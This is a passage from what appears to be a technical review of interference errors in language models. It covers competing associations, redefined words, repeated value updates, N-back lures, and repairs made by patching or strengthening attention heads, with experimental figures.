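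The researchers attribute this to a change in which facts account for most of the remaining error. Training adjusts the network to reduce its total error, or *loss*. Suppose dominant statements outnumber rarer ones by five to one. At first the model is equally bad at all of them, so the rarer statements contribute a sixth of the loss, and most of the adjustment reduces error on the dominant ones. Once the loss on each dominant statement has fallen to a twentieth of its original value, with the loss on the rarer ones unchanged, the rarer statements contribute 1 / (1 + 5 × 0.05), or 80%, of the total. Most of the adjustment then reduces error on the rarer statements. In the actual runs, the rate began to fall as the rarer facts' share of the loss approached its peak.

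Overshadowing began earlier in larger models, but they also recovered from it faster. A comparison of model sizes can therefore favor either larger or smaller models, depending on when in training it is made, and the size law may describe a stage of training more than a lasting property of large models. Larger datasets delayed recovery because they contained more rare facts to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why overshadowing persists in commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and may never train enough on many rare facts to recover.

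Many of the early errors probably occur because the model doesn't yet know that one token changes the answer, so it gives the answer that usually follows the context. The error rate later fell to 0% even though the dominant fact was still as strong in the training data, so a model can learn to keep the common and rarer facts apart while remembering both.

Attention heads seem to be involved in telling the facts apart. Only one of the five tokens in each prompt distinguished the two facts, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give that token 0.2 of the total. As errors fell, heads that gave it more than 0.2 appeared in the part of the network that Huang and colleagues had identified as relevant, and as errors rose, some of those heads disappeared. In one snapshot, the rarer answer overtook the dominant one at the layer containing such a head. This evidence is correlational, but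 a causal link is plausible because a model can't use a token that none of its heads attends to.

They also pruned a fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model, removing connections that contributed little to distinguishing the facts, and the rarer answer then ranked first. However, for each question they chose the amount of pruning that most favoured the correct answer, which partly guaranteed success. The result suggests that the answer was recoverable from the network, but not that pruning would help when nobody knows the answer in advance.

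### TrapQA and the key-task model

Because nobody can count every way of stating a fact in real training data, Hu and colleagues instead look for questions where a common association should lead to the wrong answer. Their question set, TrapQA, has one part about scientists and one about everyday actions. They also offer a theory of why models fail.

In the theory, called the *key-task model*, a language model picks out a feature of the prompt (the *key*), retrieves a *task* to perform on it, and answers by doing that task. In the car-wash question, the key "50 metres" leads to the task of choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" leads to working out what the errand requires. The language model gives each path from key to task a weight, and the probability of an answer is the weighted sum of its probabilities along all the paths.

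Hu and colleagues then prove a theorem about when a shortcut wins. In simplified notation,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (f_s / f_c) × (c_s / c_c)

where f_s and f_c are how often the shortcut path and the correct path occur in training, and c_s and c_c are how confidently each path leads to its own answer. If the shortcut is 20 times as common and the two are equally confident, the wrong answer is favoured by about 20 to 1.

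The proof assumes that only two paths matter, that each leads almost only to its own answer, and that the shortcut is at least as confident as the correct path. These are simplifications, but the conclusion that the more common path wins depends mostly on a fourth assumption. This is that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two paths, so their odds depend only on how common each was in training. A sentence such as "this scientist never received the Nobel Prize" would then have no effect on which path the model follows.

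Hu and colleagues say the assumption describes cases where the two candidates rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned how to use context to choose between them. They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to some factor B. The model still follows the shortcut if the shortcut is more than B² times as common (25 times for B = 5), again given suitable confidence. This version is more realistic, but it can't be used to make predictions until someone measures B and the training frequencies, which Hu and colleagues did not do.

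In the car-wash experiments, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, a trip for which walking is fine when it's near. In all seven open models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, but it was lower throughout for the car wash, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points of log-odds depending on the model. The odds of driving were therefore between 7 and about 24,000 times higher for the car wash than for the coffee shop. Even so, the six models that recommended walking to the car wash switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

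The prompt changed the odds, often by a lot. The errors occurred because the preference for walking was strong enough to outweigh this change. This result agrees with the weaker version of the theorem and contradicts the assumption behind the simple version, at least for this question.

#### Choosing between two scientists

Hu and colleagues built the scientist questions from 9,090 Wikipedia profiles. They removed the names and kept the pairs with the most similar profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out only one of them. Filtering left 2,925 questions. In the Einstein and Witten question, for example, both men gave the Gibbs Lecture and became foreign members of the Royal Society, so only the lack of a Nobel Prize distinguishes Witten from Einstein.

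Each model answered with only the two names to choose from, and again with both profiles in the prompt. In separate conversations, it answered an isolated-fact question about each scientist.

| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors with both facts right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
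| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |

Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with those of the other models. For the other models, a third to three-fifths of the errors occurred even though the model answered both facts correctly.

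Lucky guesses could account for some of this. Claude at low thinking made 699 errors. It had both facts right in 424 of them (61%), one right in 266 and neither right in 9. Suppose, pessimistically, that it answered every fact it didn't know by tossing a coin. Then the 9 errors with neither fact right imply about 36 in which it knew neither, and the 266 with one right imply about 496 in which it knew only one. That leaves about 167 errors, or 24%, in which it knew both. If the wrong answers reflected firm false beliefs instead of guesses, the figure would remain 61%.

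Even the lower figure is substantial, and a model needs only one of the two facts to answer correctly. If it knows that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, it can rule him out without knowing anything about Witten. On 178 questions, Claude knew the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist but missed the other fact, and it still chose the wrong scientist on 35% of them.

Ignorance therefore doesn't explain all the errors, but the others could come from weak access rather than interference. The isolated question names Einstein and the Nobel Prize together, which is a strong cue. The main question gives a long description and asks who it describes, so the model has to recall the relevant fact about each candidate without that cue. It may fail to do so even when no competing association gets in the way. Extra thinking cut Claude's errors from 23.9% to 6.2% but, as with WikiProfile, the gain doesn't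 show what caused the errors.

#### What the profiles change

When the prompt included both profiles, the errors almost disappeared. The models could therefore interpret the constraint, including the word "never", and could compare two people when given the facts.

This doesn't show that competition caused the errors. Einstein's profile lists the Nobel Prize in Physics among his awards and Witten's does not, so a model can now infer the answer from the prompt. That would help even a model that had learned nothing about either man, as well as one that had learned the fact but couldn't recall it. The prompt also still contains whatever linked the description to Einstein.

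A more informative test would keep the names and the constraint but remove the description, asking only which of the two men never received the Nobel Prize. If Claude got that right and the full question wrong, the description would be the likely cause of the error. Replacing the description with a neutral one of the same length would then control for length.

#### The test against fame

Models made fewer errors in all eight settings when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, the opposite of what we would expect if common associations displace rarer ones because they are common. Hu and colleagues scored fame by the views, length and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, and Claude at low thinking erred on 17% of those, compared with 34% of the others.

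This is evidence against a general bias towards famous names. It also fits poorly with the simplest form of the theorem, in which the keys are the two candidates and the more frequent one starts with an advantage. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a specific association, such as one between a person and an award or a university. That could be true, but they did not measure how common those associations are in the training data.

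Models are also more accurate about famous people, so they're more likely to get right the fact that rules a famous candidate out. This could hide any bias towards famous names. Comparing only the questions on which the model got both facts right would remove much of this problem.

All eight settings failed the same ten questions, including one in which the model must choose between the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold on the basis of an award. If each setting had failed independently at its own rate, the expected number of shared failures would be far below one. Associations that the models share because of similar training data could explain the overlap, but so could obscure facts or a few faulty questions.

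#### Everyday actions

The other part of TrapQA has 500 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. Hu and colleagues found tempting associations using a database of the words people think of when they hear another word. In one scenario, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. DeepSeek V3.2 chose wrongly in 36.4% of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2%, GPT-5.2 in 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%. In 42% of the scenarios, at least one model chose wrongly.

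These results are weaker evidence of interference than the results about the scientists, because no questions tested whether the models knew each fact on its own. The researchers wrote the scenarios to contain a tempting shortcut, but they didn't remove it to see whether the answer changed.

A model can also score well on such a test just by favouring the safe choice, as with the car wash. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios in which changing a word or two removes the hidden constraint, such as replacing a couch that needs moving with a lamp. All ten models they tested sometimes chose the more demanding action when nothing required it, in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for people.

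The same tendency can also produce errors that look like shortcuts. In another TrapQA scenario, a payroll office scans receipts while a toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The right answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. It may have followed a common association between claims and original receipts, or applied the toll agency's rule to the payroll office. In the second case, the interference would come from an instruction in the prompt rather than an association learned in training.

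### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

When a prompt redefines a word, it supplies the right answer, so researchers don't need to find out what the model has stored. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapts the human Stroop task in this way. A prompt might state that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and then ask for a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The target is "forest", and the competitor is "hospital", which the ordinary meaning of "doctor" supports.

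The matched control replaces "doctor" with a word that has few strong associations, such as "class", in both the definition and the question. The target and competitor stay the same, so any difference in how common "forest" and "hospital" are doesn't affect the comparison. In this experiment, *interference* is the margin in the control minus the margin with the familiar word.

In the doctor example, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma had an average margin of 16.6 across six neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.6 points. The model still preferred "forest", but by odds of about 3,000 to 1 instead of 17 million to 1. A test that recorded only which word the model preferred would have found no difference.

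Interference can therefore be present without causing an error, because it changes the answer only when the original margin is small. If the same 8.6 points were subtracted from a margin of 5, "hospital" would be ahead by 3.6.

The very large margins may be partly because "forest" appears in the prompt and "hospital" doesn't. Models tend to repeat words they have just read. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a model read that "letter" means "mouse" and then completed a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. The researchers call the increase for "letter" a priming effect. Wang's control accounts for this effect fairly well because "forest" appears in the definition in both versions.

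The drop for "mouse" is larger than the rise of "letter" alone would produce. If "letter" had taken its 59% proportionally from all the other words, "mouse" would have kept 41% of its original share, or about 7%. So the definition either lowered the score for "mouse" or raised the scores of some other words too.

#### How much the old meaning matters

Wang tested 176 redefinitions in four wordings on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in every model, from 1.3 to 2.7 points. It also appeared for every kind of redefinition:

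| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference | Extra interference per point of prior preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 3.97 | 0.20 |
| Another sense of the word | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 0.19 |
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 0.03 (not significant) |

The last column shows whether stronger associations interfere more. Wang measured the strength of the prior association by asking each model for a word related to "doctor", with no redefinition, and checking how much more likely it was to answer "hospital" than "forest". In three of the four groups, stronger associations went with more interference, even after allowing for word frequency, model size and several other differences.

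One would expect this relationship if learned associations are the competitors, and it is more specific than a general finding that odd definitions are hard. But the slopes are shallow, with ten extra points of prior preference reducing the margin by only 1.5 to 2 points. If the definition left the old association at full strength and merely added support for the new answer, as in the simple key-task picture, the expected reduction would be closer to ten. The models apparently discount most of the old meaning. Some of the shallowness may come from the measurement, though, because part of the preference for "hospital" is unrelated to "doctor" and would also be present in the control.

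Wang found no reliable link with prior strength when a word was redefined to mean its opposite. Those prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the prompts for other redefinitions asked for "a word related to" it, so the difference could come from the wording of the question rather than the kind of redefinition. Using the same wording for both would settle this.

#### Patching the neutral version into the conflict

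Wang also used activation patching to find out what restores the lost margin. The experiment covered five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and only redefinitions as opposites that had shown interference in that model. For each one, Wang copied internal values from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the word being defined, the target word in the definition, and the familiar word in the question. Recovery is

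(patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

so 1 means that the patch restored the whole loss. Patching all three places gave average recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06.

Much of this is unsurprising, because the prompts contain different words at two of the three places, and copying early values there nearly amounts to replacing the familiar word with the neutral one. Patching those two places alone at the same layer recovered 0.59 to 0.89. Including the third place improved recovery in every model, even though the target word there is the same in both prompts and only its surroundings differ.

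Wang then kept the first two patches and took the values for the target word from a different redefinition. Recovery fell in all 142 cases and was negative on average in every model. The separate scores for the larger base model, Gemma-2-2B, show why:

| Patch | Change in target's logit | Change in competitor's logit | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three from the same redefinition | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
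| Target word from another redefinition | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

In the top row, replacing the familiar word's influence lowered the competitor's score and left the target's almost unchanged. Three other models showed a similar pattern, with the target falling by 1.4 to 1.8 points and the competitor by 3.1 to 5.6. In these four models, then, the familiar word seems to have reduced the margin mainly by raising the competitor, with little sign that it inhibited the target. In the fifth model, both scores fell substantially, but the competitor's fell more. Scores can rise or fall together without changing any probability, so the changes in individual scores are less certain than the margins.

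In the bottom row, the competitor fell even further, but the target fell more than the competitor did. Weakening a competitor doesn't help if the same change also removes what supports the right answer. Measuring only the competitor would have made this patch look like a success.

The failed patch is weaker evidence about how the network connects a word to its new meaning. Values taken from another redefinition usually come from a different target word as well. If they come from the definition of "hot" as "cold", the patch may just supply "cold" as the answer, which would explain the drop for "big". Wang notes that separating the target word's identity from its connection to the word being defined would require two redefinitions with the same target.

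## How earlier items in a prompt displace later ones

A prompt can contain both the target and its competitors. Suppose it lists a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and asks for the latest reading. The target is 125, and the competitors are 120 and 128. As with the redefined words, the prompt supplies the answer, so a wrong answer can't be due to a fact missing from the training data. The experimenter also knows how many competitors there are and can add or remove them one at a time.

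Weak access is still a possible explanation, since a model may fail to find one line in a long text even when nothing competes with it. Adding old readings also makes the prompt longer, so these experiments need controls of the same length without the old readings.

### Repeated updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories. For example, "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock, then to Basquiat and finally to seascape, with updates to other categories shuffled in between. At the end, the model had to give the last value of every category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400, and each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models. The size of a model's context window (how much text it can take in at once) made no significant difference.

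With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came shortly before the last one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from earlier in the prompt. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, or no value at all, so interference from old values doesn't explain the entire collapse in accuracy.

At 400 updates per category the stream has 18,400 entries, and its length might explain the decline. To test this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when asked about two categories, but right less than 5% of the time when asked about 46. Length alone therefore does not prevent recall, which makes it a less likely cause of the decline. But the test does not show that old values are the cause, because each category had the same number of them in both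 cases and only the number of answers changed.

The order of the updates also matters. When Wang and Sun didn't shuffle them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

Telling models to forget all earlier updates to a category raised scores by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a made-up exchange, in which a user asks for the current values and receives an answer before the remaining updates begin, helped more. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. This somewhat resembles the release from interference that people show when the material changes.

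People seem to cope better with repeated updates than language models do. Wang and Sun cite work by Oberauer and Vockenberg in which people's recall of the latest value levels off as updates accumulate, perhaps because people detach old values before storing new ones. Wang and Sun suggest that transformers lack this process and that their limited resistance to interference is inherent. However, Wang and Sun's experiments ended in May 2025, and some later models have solved similar tasks.

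### Asking for the first value or the last

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the last value in each category. Errors in recalling the last value reflect proactive interference, and errors in recalling the first reflect retroactive interference. With three values per category, models got about 94% right on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and 3% of the last. All 39 models did better overall on first values. The streams were identical for both questions, so differences in length or content can't explain the gap.

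When models failed to give the last value, 56% of their errors were other values from the same category and 43% were missing answers. When they failed to give the first value, the shares were 46% and 51%. Chattaraj and Raj infer two distinct mechanisms, partly from this modest difference and partly from the weak correlation between first-value and last-value scores across models. Larger models also scored higher on first values, but not reliably on last ones.

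Some of the low scores may not reflect interference. Two reasoning models, o1 and o4-mini, both scored 22.0 out of a possible 188 on last values. A model would get this score by answering perfectly with three values per category and getting nothing right with ten or more. Both models did well on first values, so such a sudden drop looks more like a problem with output or scoring than competition from a few old values.

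In people, new material usually disrupts old material more than old disrupts new when the test comes soon after learning. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that models differ because every later token can attend to the early ones, which gives early text more influence. They didn't test this explanation inside a model. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the advantage of newer material in Underwood's experiment disappeared with time, and the models had no comparable delay.

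Findings also conflict on which old values intrude. Chattaraj and Raj found that with three values per category, most intrusions came from the start of the stream, whereas Wang and Sun found that at low loads, most came from just before the last value.

### Old values of the right variable

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task that makes errors easier to interpret. The prompt assigns a value to a variable, changes it zero or more times among unrelated lines, and asks for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect at every length when the variable had no old values. With two old values, its accuracy fell from 91% in 20-line prompts to 70% in 80-line prompts, and with eight, it fell from 51% to 38%. Longer prompts therefore made the effect of old values worse.

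In 331 of its 333 errors, Qwen gave an old value of the right variable. In the other two, it gave a value from elsewhere in the prompt. With eight old values, Qwen gave the most recent one in 44% of the old-value errors, compared with 12.5% if it had picked among them at random. This doesn't fit a general advantage for early text. Qwen also had some information about order, since a model with none would be right only a third of the time with two old values and a ninth of the time with eight.

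In a harder version, the prompt gave 256 old identifiers for one item before giving its current identifier. As a control, Guo and colleagues assigned the old identifiers to a different item, which kept the number of updates and the word count the same. Each model answered 36 prompts of each kind.

| Model | Correct with 256 old values | Correct with those updates redirected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 36 |
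| GPT-4o | 3 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 36 |

For Qwen and GPT-4o, this is close to the matched control needed to test for interference. The experimenters chose the competitors, the target was in the prompt, and the models answered correctly again when the old values no longer belonged to the item. However, the control also makes the task simpler, because only one value belongs to the item and the model doesn't have to work out which is latest.

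### Whether the current value was still readable

A model that answers with an old value may still have worked out which value is current. If it hadn't, the current value should be hard to read from its activations. Guo and colleagues tested this with 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music and learning styles. They trained linear probes on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to pick the current value from 21 possibilities. When the models gave an old value, the probes still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

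The current value was therefore recoverable, but many of the errors may have been reasonable readings of an unclear remark. In half of the dialogues, the user later says "I am still thinking about" the old value, which could suggest a change of mind. These dialogues produced 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to state that the old value no longer applied, the rate of old-value answers in these dialogues fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. If Qwen interpreted the original remark as a change of mind, the probe recovered an update that Qwen treated as withdrawn.

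Another experiment avoids this ambiguity by using pairs of prompts that contained the same messages and differed only in the position of one, which stated that the old value no longer applied. When that message was closer to the question, Qwen answered with the old value 37% of the time, up from 15%. Mentioning a competing value near the question can thus make a model more likely to give it, even when the message rejects that value. GPT-4o never answered with the old value in either condition.

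### Where attention went

An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* computed at each earlier position. The better they match, the higher the score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Guo and colleagues measured the old values' share of a model's total attention to old and current values. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

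Even the Qwen result is hard to interpret. Most of Qwen's old-value answers came from dialogues with the unclear remark, while 396 of its 471 correct answers came from dialogues without it. The comparison adjusts for prompt length but not for whether the remark was present, which could account for part of the gap.

Patching gives better evidence. Guo and colleagues took 120 simple-task prompts that Qwen had answered incorrectly and renamed the variable in the earlier lines without changing the old values. Qwen answered the renamed versions correctly. Copying the old values' keys from the successful run into the failed one restored 49% of the lost margin on average. Copying the current value's key instead made the margin 21% worse. The problem was therefore mainly that the old lines matched the question too well, which fits competition better than inhibition of the target. Some recovery was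 to be expected, though, because the copied keys came from lines about differently named variables.

Researchers removed individual heads in Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test every head. They used one set of examples to find the heads that most promoted old values, then switched those heads off and tested the model on 73 other old-value errors. This corrected 38.4% of the errors, compared with an average of 8.7% for random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. Of these random sets, 95% corrected between 0.8% and 29.9%. The chosen heads clearly contribute to the errors, but most of the errors remained after they were removed.

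One influential attention head put 75% of its attention on the current value when the model answered correctly and 40% when the model gave an old value. The information the head could pass on about the current value hardly differed between the two cases, so at least in this head, the model failed to select the current value rather than to store it.

Text after the update also affects the outcome. When Guo and colleagues repaired the key of the current value in Pythia, they fixed 93% of failures if the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% if the rest of the conversation came first. The current value also became harder to read in this small model. The probe's average probability for it fell from 0.81 just after the update to 0.35 at the final question, though this was still above the about 0.22 that shuffled labels could produce.

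### How several old values can add up

Guo and colleagues explain the effect of repeated updates with a model that has one attention layer and copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current value's attention score is 3 points higher than each old value's. Its attention weight is then e³, or about 20, times that of each old value. With k old values, the probability of copying the current value is about 20 / (20 + k).

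| Old values | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the current value | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The current value's score never changes, but its share shrinks as old values accumulate. Mensink and Raaijmakers' model of human recall works the same way. The calculation could also explain the shape of Wang and Sun's curve, since each doubling in the table brings a drop of 13 to 17 points.

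But the account doesn't fully explain the errors. With 20 old values, the current one still has 20 times the weight of any single old value. Guo and colleagues had the models choose the highest-scoring token at each step, so a model that weighted the values this way would always be right. The weights of the old values don't add together, because each is a different answer. For an error to occur, at least one old value must score higher than the current one.

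If scores vary between prompts, an old value is more likely to outscore the current one when there are more old values. Suppose each old value independently has a 5% chance of doing so. At least one will outscore the current value 10% of the time with two old values and 34% of the time with eight. Qwen's error rates in 20-line prompts were 9% with two and 49% with eight, so the extra chances could explain much, but not all, of the increase. In the Pythia head described above, the strongest old value did score slightly higher on average than the current one when the model erred.

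A more recent value isn't guaranteed a higher attention score either. Many models encode position in a way that makes attention scores rise and fall with distance, as a sum of waves. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every 10 tokens. If the current value is 1 token back and an old one is 5 back, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. If both are 5 tokens further back, the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the old one. Real models combine many waves and can learn to use order, so the example shows only that the design doesn't ensure the latest value scores highest.

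### Long histories in stronger models

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the repeated-update task, but Guo and colleagues found failures in other strong models on a harder one. Each log starts with 16 items in 16 slots and then lists 2,048 operations. Each operation cycles the contents of two to four slots, but some operations never take effect. When asked what a given slot held at the end, GPT-5.6 Sol was right for 9 of 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 was right for 18 and reached its output limit on another 9. Both were right all 40 times when the prompt simply listed the final contents.

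These errors look like failures to track a long history rather than failures to select the current value. The final contents never appear in the log, so the model has to work them out. In all 13 of its wrong answers, Opus named an item that the slot had held earlier. This is very weak evidence of interference, because with only 16 items and hundreds of moves, almost any wrong guess will be an item the slot once held.

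In one failed log, Opus correctly traced the item backwards through 210 moves, then chose the wrong slot. At that rate, a full trace would take about 280 moves. A model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would complete the trace correctly 57% of the time, close to Opus's 58% accuracy on completed answers.

Sol got none of four pilot logs right. It got all four right when Guo and colleagues either cancelled the irrelevant operations and kept every necessary one, or inserted the correct contents before the last 512 operations and left the earlier log in place. The second result shows that the old material alone didn't cause the failures. The difficulty seems to be finding the next relevant operation many times in a row. Irrelevant operations may compete with relevant ones, but this differs from an old value displacing a new one.

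### Misdirected attention or a corrupted decision

Even in a short prompt, a model could give the wrong answer because it attends to the wrong item, or because other items distort its decision after it has found the right one. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tried to separate these explanations with the *N-back task*, in which a person or model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. A *lure* is a letter that matches one at the wrong distance. Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

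Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a real match, these heads usually gave the correct position at least as much attention as its neighbours. They gave a neighbour more attention in a median of 7% to 16% of misses, depending on N, but in the largest model the figure was 68% at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. When models mistook a lure for a match, a neighbouring position received more attention than the correct one 91% to 96% of the time.

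So attention was on the correct letter in most misses, but not in the lure errors typical of the task. Gong argues that the heads attend to the current letter wherever it occurred, and that the model then mistakenly treats the lure as a match. Linear probes support this. They separated matches from lures almost perfectly at N = 2, and in the median model they correctly classified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. The models therefore had information about position available but made little use of it in their decisions.

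Gong then compared how two interventions changed d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches, in units of their spread. Concentrating the attention of the top three heads raised d′ by 0.05 in the median case. Removing half of the information about letter identity from every earlier item except the target raised it by 0.60, mainly by reducing false alarms. Removing an equally large random part of the internal values had almost no effect.

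This is good evidence that the other letters cause many of the errors. It doesn't rule out misdirected attention, though, because the heads find letters by their identity, so blurring a lure should also make it attract less attention. Concentrating attention also wouldn't help if most of it were already on the lure. Misdirected attention and unused information about position may both contribute to lure errors.

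Gong also trained small transformers from scratch on the task. Those with two layers and a suitable position encoding did well at every N tested, so the decline isn't inherent to transformers, at least on this task.

### Fan effects

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, looked for the fan effect in two open models, Mistral and SOLAR, measuring confidence instead of response time. They gave the models a list of sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio" and asked whether a given person was in a given place. For pairs not on the list, both models were less confident that the pair was absent when more sentences mentioned the person. More sentences about the place lowered Mistral's confidence but raised SOLAR's. For pairs on the list, the number of sentences had no significant effect.

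Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance when they varied the number of associations from 1 to 20. As the number grew, models still almost always recognised the facts they had read, but they accepted more false combinations of familiar parts. For example, after reading that the nurse is in the studio and the doctor is in the park, a model might agree that the nurse is in the park. In people, extra associations also slow the recognition of true sentences, but in the models they seem to have increased support for wrong combinations without making the true ones harder to find.

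## Which errors can be repaired by changing parts of the network

An interference error should be repairable without giving the model new information. The network already contains the target, so removing the competitor's support should be enough. This works only if a few components supply most of that support and the target doesn't need them. The same change should not repair an ignorance error, because the network doesn't contain the target and removing one wrong answer leaves only other wrong answers.

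In the toy case, the target scores 6, the competitor scores 8, and the best background answer scores about 3. The table shows four versions of this case. In each, an experimenter switches off the two heads that add most to the competitor's score.

| Case | Target | Competitor | Answer afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interference, two heads supply most of the support | 6 → 6 | 8 → 1 | Target |
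| Interference, the target needs the same two heads | 6 → 2 | 8 → 1 | Another wrong answer |
| Interference, hundreds of components supply the support | 6 → 6 | 8 → 7 | Competitor |
| Ignorance | 0 → 0 | 8 → 1 | Another wrong answer |

Removing parts of the network corrects only one of the three interference errors, so a failed repair is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. A successful repair is better evidence of interference, unless the question has only two possible answers, as in the car-wash case.

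### Strengthening the reliable components

The parentheses study by Rai and colleagues achieved the largest repair, by strengthening good components instead of removing bad ones. Before the repair, all seven models were almost perfect on tasks that needed one or two closing parentheses. When four were needed, Llama2-7b was right 1% of the time and the four GPT-2 models were never right. GPT-2 XL, the largest of these, also failed every prompt that needed three.

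The researchers scored each component by how much it alone adds to each token's logit. They counted a component as right on a prompt if it added more to the correct closing token than to any of the other three, and as accurate on a task if it was right on at least 70% of the prompts used for scoring. Few components were accurate on more than one task. Of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, 38 were accurate on one task, three on two, one on three and none on all four.

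A second measure counts a component as promoting a token if it gives that token at least half the score it gives its top token. A few components promoted the right token on most of the prompts that called for it, but none promoted it only on those prompts. For example, a head might promote the tokens for both three and four parentheses whenever several are open, which would always raise the score of the right token but also raise the score of a wrong one. Rai and colleagues call this *noisy promotion*.

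Neurons are especially prone to interference. The CodeLlama neuron described earlier, which can't promote the token for three parentheses without also promoting the token for four, multiplies its fixed vector by −1.04 on average when the code needs one closing parenthesis, and by 1.29 when it needs four. This change of sign makes it favour opposite answers on the two tasks. The model's answer depends on many such components, each of which raises several tokens at once.

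The researchers ranked heads by the number of tasks on which each was accurate, breaking ties with a score that rewards promoting the right token and penalises promoting it on the wrong prompts. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a fixed number between 1.1 and 2, chosen on separate prompts, and tested each model on 150 new prompts per task. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small with four parentheses.

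Multiplying a head's output gives the network no new information about the prompt. If it had simply favored the longer tokens on every prompt, it would have ruined performance on the tasks with one and two parentheses, but the models stayed nearly perfect on those. GPT-2 XL must therefore have distinguished the four cases internally, even while it failed every prompt in two of them.

That is strong evidence that ignorance doesn't explain the errors, at least for these prompts. The prompts within each task differ only in a three-digit number, so a head could succeed by recognising four fixed patterns without being able to count parentheses in general. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit. The change did little harm to other coding, though. Strengthening 20 heads lowered CodeLlama-7b's score on a standard programming test by 0.6 points, but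 raised Pythia-6.9b's by 0.6 and Llama2-7b's by 5.5.

### Why strengthening is a different test from removal

Rai and colleagues conclude that faulty components overshadowed sound ones. Their experiment shows that sound components existed, but it can't show that a few faulty ones caused the errors. Suppose ten sound heads give the right token a lead of 4 points, while the rest of the network gives a wrong token a lead of 6, so the wrong token wins by 2. Multiplying the sound heads' output by 1.6 raises their lead to 6.4, and the right token wins by 0.4.

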